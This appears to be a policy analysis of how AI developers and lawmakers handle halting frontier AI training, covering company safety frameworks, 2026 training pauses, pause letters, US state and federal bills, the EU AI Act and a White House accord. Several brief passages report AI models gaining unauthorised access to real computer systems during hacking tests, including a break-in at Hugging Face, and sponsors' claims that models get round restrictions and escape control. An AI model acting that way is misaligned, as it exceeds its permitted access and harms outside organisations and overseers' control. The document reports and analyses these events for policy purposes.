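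Anthropic has since begun placing evaluators from outside organisations inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. They should notice problems sooner than someone reading a report twice a year. Access to the full reports within the company has narrowed a little. Since July, Anthropic has had to show them to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously had to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance.

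### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. At the more serious "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a more direct promise to stop than anything left in Anthropic's policy, and it applies even if OpenAI is not ahead of its competitors. But OpenAI's policy also has an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

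Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less definite. The February 2025 version provides for a response plan when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan may include pausing deployment or further development. The company also warns that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A September 2025 revision extended the framework's safety reviews beyond public releases to some large internal uses of a model.

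| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training must stop | In two situations that depend on competitors | At the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed point; a hold is one possible response |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
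| If competitors are careless | No duty to delay | May relax safeguards, with a public statement | May not adopt some measures |
| Power of outside reviewers | To publish criticism | To advise | To advise |

All three companies wrote their own rules, can amend them, and decide whether their own models have reached a threshold. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions by the company's leadership, and Anthropic's trust is somewhat further removed from management. Neither is as separate from the developer as the planned US review panel is from the pathogen researchers it will judge.

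### Training that has stopped

OpenAI is known to have stopped some training in August 2026, after two warnings. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Tests then suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule this out and was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

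Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

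This is the clearest known case of a company halting training when a model approached a threshold in its own policy. Whether the policy caused the halt is less clear, because OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to stop under any policy. The pause was also narrower than the general halt in development that the framework requires at the Critical level, possibly because OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra had reached that level.

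OpenAI used the pause to tighten and test the environments in which it trains models. Like the biologists at Asilomar, it worked on containment and did not have to show that the model was harmless. On 1 September, two weeks after the announcement, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest hacking tools available only to a limited group of testers.

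Anthropic also paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models that summer and stopped outside organisations from testing those models' hacking skills. It was responding to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and no threshold in the RSP required it to stop. Most of the training tasks had resumed by 1 September, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026), while others were waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

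On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the general release of its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The model therefore waits by default, and Anthropic decides when its progress is satisfactory. The delay does not halt training, so it does little about the risks that a model poses inside the company.

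Amodei still rejects a pause in development as a whole as "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Under that promise, work continues unless the company's own leaders become convinced of the danger.

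## Bills and public appeals to halt AI until it is safe

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stopped alone would only help less careful rivals. A halt binding every developer would avoid that problem, at least within one country. Since 2023, campaigners have published two widely signed appeals for such a halt, and American lawmakers have introduced several bills. These proposals differ on what should stop and what would allow it to resume. Several concern superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

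| Demand | What would stop | What would end the halt | Who would decide | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, spent writing safety protocols | Not stated | No leading company announced a pause |
| California's SB 1047, early text (2024) | Training of very large models without assurance of safety or strict precautions | The assurance or the precautions | The developer, certifying to a state office | Softened, then vetoed |
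| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not stated | Bills proposing a ban in the US and UK |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment | Congress | Not passed |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence, and systems with listed warning signs | Nothing | Nobody | Not passed |
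| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: pause | Other advanced AI | A staffed federal department with rules in place | The new department | Not passed |

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 executives and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter also asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

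The letter called on developers and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for a criminal conviction and is stricter than anything an AI company has adopted. The letter did not specify who would judge whether the protocols met this standard, or whether training could resume if they were not ready in time.

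The limit was also hard to apply because developers learn how powerful a model is mainly by training it. The amount of computing power used in training might have served as a substitute measure, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4.

No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and OpenAI kept developing GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing. The pause proposed to academic biologists in 1974 covered a few experiments, and most work in their field could continue. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop the work they expected to make money from, and offered no way to check that competitors had stopped too.

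The letter may have had more effect on public debate. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November, and several companies published safety policies around the same time. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement replaced the letter's minimum period with a condition about evidence, and it did not seek to restrict ordinary AI products.

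It did not explain how to measure either condition. Alta Charo's objection to the 2015 gene-editing moratorium, which was to last until an undefined "societal consensus", also applies here.

The obvious way to look for a scientific consensus is to survey researchers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. There was clearly no consensus that advanced AI would be safe. If researchers were closer to agreement, a survey would be harder to interpret, because the result would depend on who counted as an expert. Suppose 80% of researchers at AI companies and 40% of academics thought a plan for building superintelligence was safe, and that consensus meant two-thirds. Support would be 72% on a panel with four company researchers for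 every academic, which is enough to lift the ban, but only 60% on a panel with equal numbers of each.

A standing scientific panel might do better than a survey, since its members would have to examine the same evidence and explain their disagreements. Bengio already chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments but is not meant to license anything. A panel would also need a specific proposal to assess, because scientists cannot sensibly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely" without knowing who plans to build it and how. In practice, a developer would first have to present something like a safety case.

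The institute published a poll of American adults in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. This is decent evidence that public buy-in was missing in the United States. The poll does not show how much support would count as strong, or whether people outside the country that builds the system would have a say, although they would share the risk.

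A legislative vote produces a decision with legal authority. A citizens' panel would have more time to learn about the question, as the Cambridge review board on recombinant DNA did. Either would be better than a poll for finding out what people think after hearing the arguments. But the public would still depend on experts to know whether the system was safe, so public support and expert agreement on safety are not fully independent conditions.

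### From assurance to disclosure in California

California came closer than any other American state to requiring evidence of safety before training. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its early text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic computer calculations) and models of similar ability.

Before training such a model, the developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, while leaving a margin for error and allowing for later modifications. If it could, it certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, follow a written safety protocol, and refrain from training if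 an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

Inconclusive evidence would therefore have led to extra precautions, but not necessarily a halt. Even so, critics in companies and universities objected that nobody could honestly predict a model's abilities before training it. They also worried that developers who publish their models' weights would have to answer for what strangers later did with the models.

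Wiener accepted major amendments in August 2024. They removed the new state office and the threat of perjury, and they limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm occurred. They also replaced the requirement to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care".

The change from requiring assurance to requiring care moved much of the burden of proof from the developer to the state. A developer with inconclusive evidence cannot give assurance that its model is safe. Care concerns the developer's conduct, so a company that ran the usual tests, learned little from them and went ahead might still have been careful, and in a lawsuit the state would have had to show that it was not.

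Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill that September. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them, that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. His point about small models is sound. But a rule that applies before training has to rely on something like size, because the size of a training run is one of the few things a developer knows in advance, and the model's uses may not become clear until long after training.

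A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They do not have to give any assurance or get approval before they train a model.

SB 53 gives companies' own promises some legal force, since a developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. A company could therefore remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this rule. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

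New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Both states ended up requiring companies to disclose how they handle risk. This gives outsiders better evidence, but the companies still make the decisions about training.

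Pressure for stricter oversight has since returned. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a British bill has the same aim. The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

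The American bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's text covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published with the announcement, had set a lower threshold that included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

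The bill would also forbid systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes one of them, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

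A pause on other advanced AI would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

A person who violated the bans or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company could be permanently dissolved through a legal action, according to MeriTalk's explanation of what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

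#### What would end the bans and the pause

Only the pause has a condition for ending. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, including a process for reviewing models. As with the 2014 US pause on funding for virus research, the condition is that a procedure be in place, and nobody would have to show that the paused work was safe. Developers would have to supply evidence only afterwards, to get a model approved.

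This makes the length of the pause depend on politics as much as on science. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years, although ending it required only a new policy. Ending this one would require Congress to fund a department and the president to fill its posts. A president could prolong the pause by leaving those posts empty, or end it quickly with weak rules.

The bill's ban on superintelligence would remain in place regardless of the evidence unless Congress changed the law, whereas the October 2025 statement would lift its prohibition if scientists and the public were satisfied. If superintelligence cannot be made safe, an unconditional ban is more candid than one that would end only on a condition nobody could meet. But it is harder to defend to someone who expects large benefits from superintelligence and thinks researchers could learn to control it.

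Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objects for a similar reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports creating an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what people intend. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and limited to one country.

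A developer might free a model from the ban on precursor traits by removing the trait, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The developer would then have to show that the model had lost the ability, not just stopped displaying it in tests.

#### Whether the bill bans today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalise systems already in use because of what later systems might do. Its main evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. The ban covers building, possessing or funding such a system, and people could be punished for reckless as well as intentional violations.

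This criticism is strong as a reading of the bill. It would be stronger still if a court treated as evidence Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. The bill's wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives people, but presumably nobody wants to imprison its author. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the danger that seems to worry Casar most, only once and doesn't define it.

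Casar has answered that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only to models above a certain size. But he has not answered the complaint about precursor traits, which could keep a leading model illegal even after the pause ended. If the sponsors are right about what today's models can do, ending the pause would mainly allow large models that are less capable than today's leading ones. The sponsors could accept this, since they say today's models are already escaping control, but they would then be defending a much longer halt than "pause" suggests.

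The size limit is low by current standards. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover new models of GPT-4's size, which the 2023 letter would have allowed.

#### Company promises, rivals and cost

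The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they lacked adequate safeguards, and says none of them has taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had halted some training two weeks before. It also omits that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February, which would have helped the sponsors' case. Casar argues more broadly that letting companies choose how much risk to accept "is not how this works in any other industry". His claim holds for drug makers and nuclear plants, which need a licence, but many other industries operate without one.

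A law would solve part of the problem that led Anthropic to retreat, because American competitors would all have to stop together and none would fall behind another. Foreign companies could continue, and Casar acknowledges that people in the industry object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

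The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. But the American halt would start at once, whether or not the negotiations succeeded. Supporters can argue that a country is more credible in asking others to stop if it has already stopped. Opponents can reply that such a country has already given up what it could have offered in exchange. President Trump is closer to the opponents' view and describes AI as a race the United States is winning.

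Even if every country joined the pause, patients might also wait longer for a treatment that a more capable model would have helped to find. Sunstein makes this objection to strict precaution in general. The sponsors reply in effect that existing and smaller systems can supply many of these benefits. Nobody has estimated how much benefit would be lost, and the loss would depend heavily on how long the department took to write its rules.

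Some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement reported by the Associated Press that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These endorsements come from a handful of people who chose to speak, so they do not show how common the fear is among their colleagues.

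Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republicans. It would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the larger bill does not do. That is difficult because AI systems already do part of the research, and a law would have to state how much they may do. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

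In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a milder bill in Congress that would require federal evaluation before deployment but would not restrict training. Developers who violated it would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

### Stopping the data centres instead

Sanders had tried another approach in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, where companies train and run their models. Inspectors can spot construction much more easily than they can predict a model's abilities, so this halt would be simpler to enforce. But it would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model in a data centre it already had.

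The conditions for lifting the moratorium go far beyond safety, so proving that a model is safe would not be enough. Congress would have to pass one or more laws under which the government reviews AI products before release to ensure that they are "safe and effective". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share its profits with the public, and ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly.

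The U.S. Senate bill would also put pressure on other countries by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This might slow competitors that depend on American chips, though it would give them another reason to make their own.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Reason (2026) adds that AI companies earn money by selling services that customers value more than the price, so the moratorium would hurt the public as well as the companies' owners. Both objections count against the moratorium if it would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, but neither addresses whether AI could cause one.

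### Rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring developers to establish safety before continuing. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach that threshold, but does not need permission to continue.

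A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to reduce any unacceptable risks first. This makes waiting the default, but each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, with a margin for error. Anthropic has signed the code, so it still has to make this judgment in Europe even though its own policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

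Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check such judgments. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are much stronger than a reviewer's right to publish criticism, but they differ from a licence because a developer can continue until the Commission intervenes.

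It is unclear how far the powers apply inside a developer's own laboratory. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which might describe these tests because the models hacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape may not meet that definition.

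The dispute matters because a model can do serious harm before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a company for selling a dangerous model in Europe but might have to ignore the training and testing that made it dangerous. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

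The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The public details of the accord do not require a company to get an auditor's permission before training a model. The auditors' first task may also be awkward, because the deadline for hiring them to check companies' internal controls is a month before the minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027.
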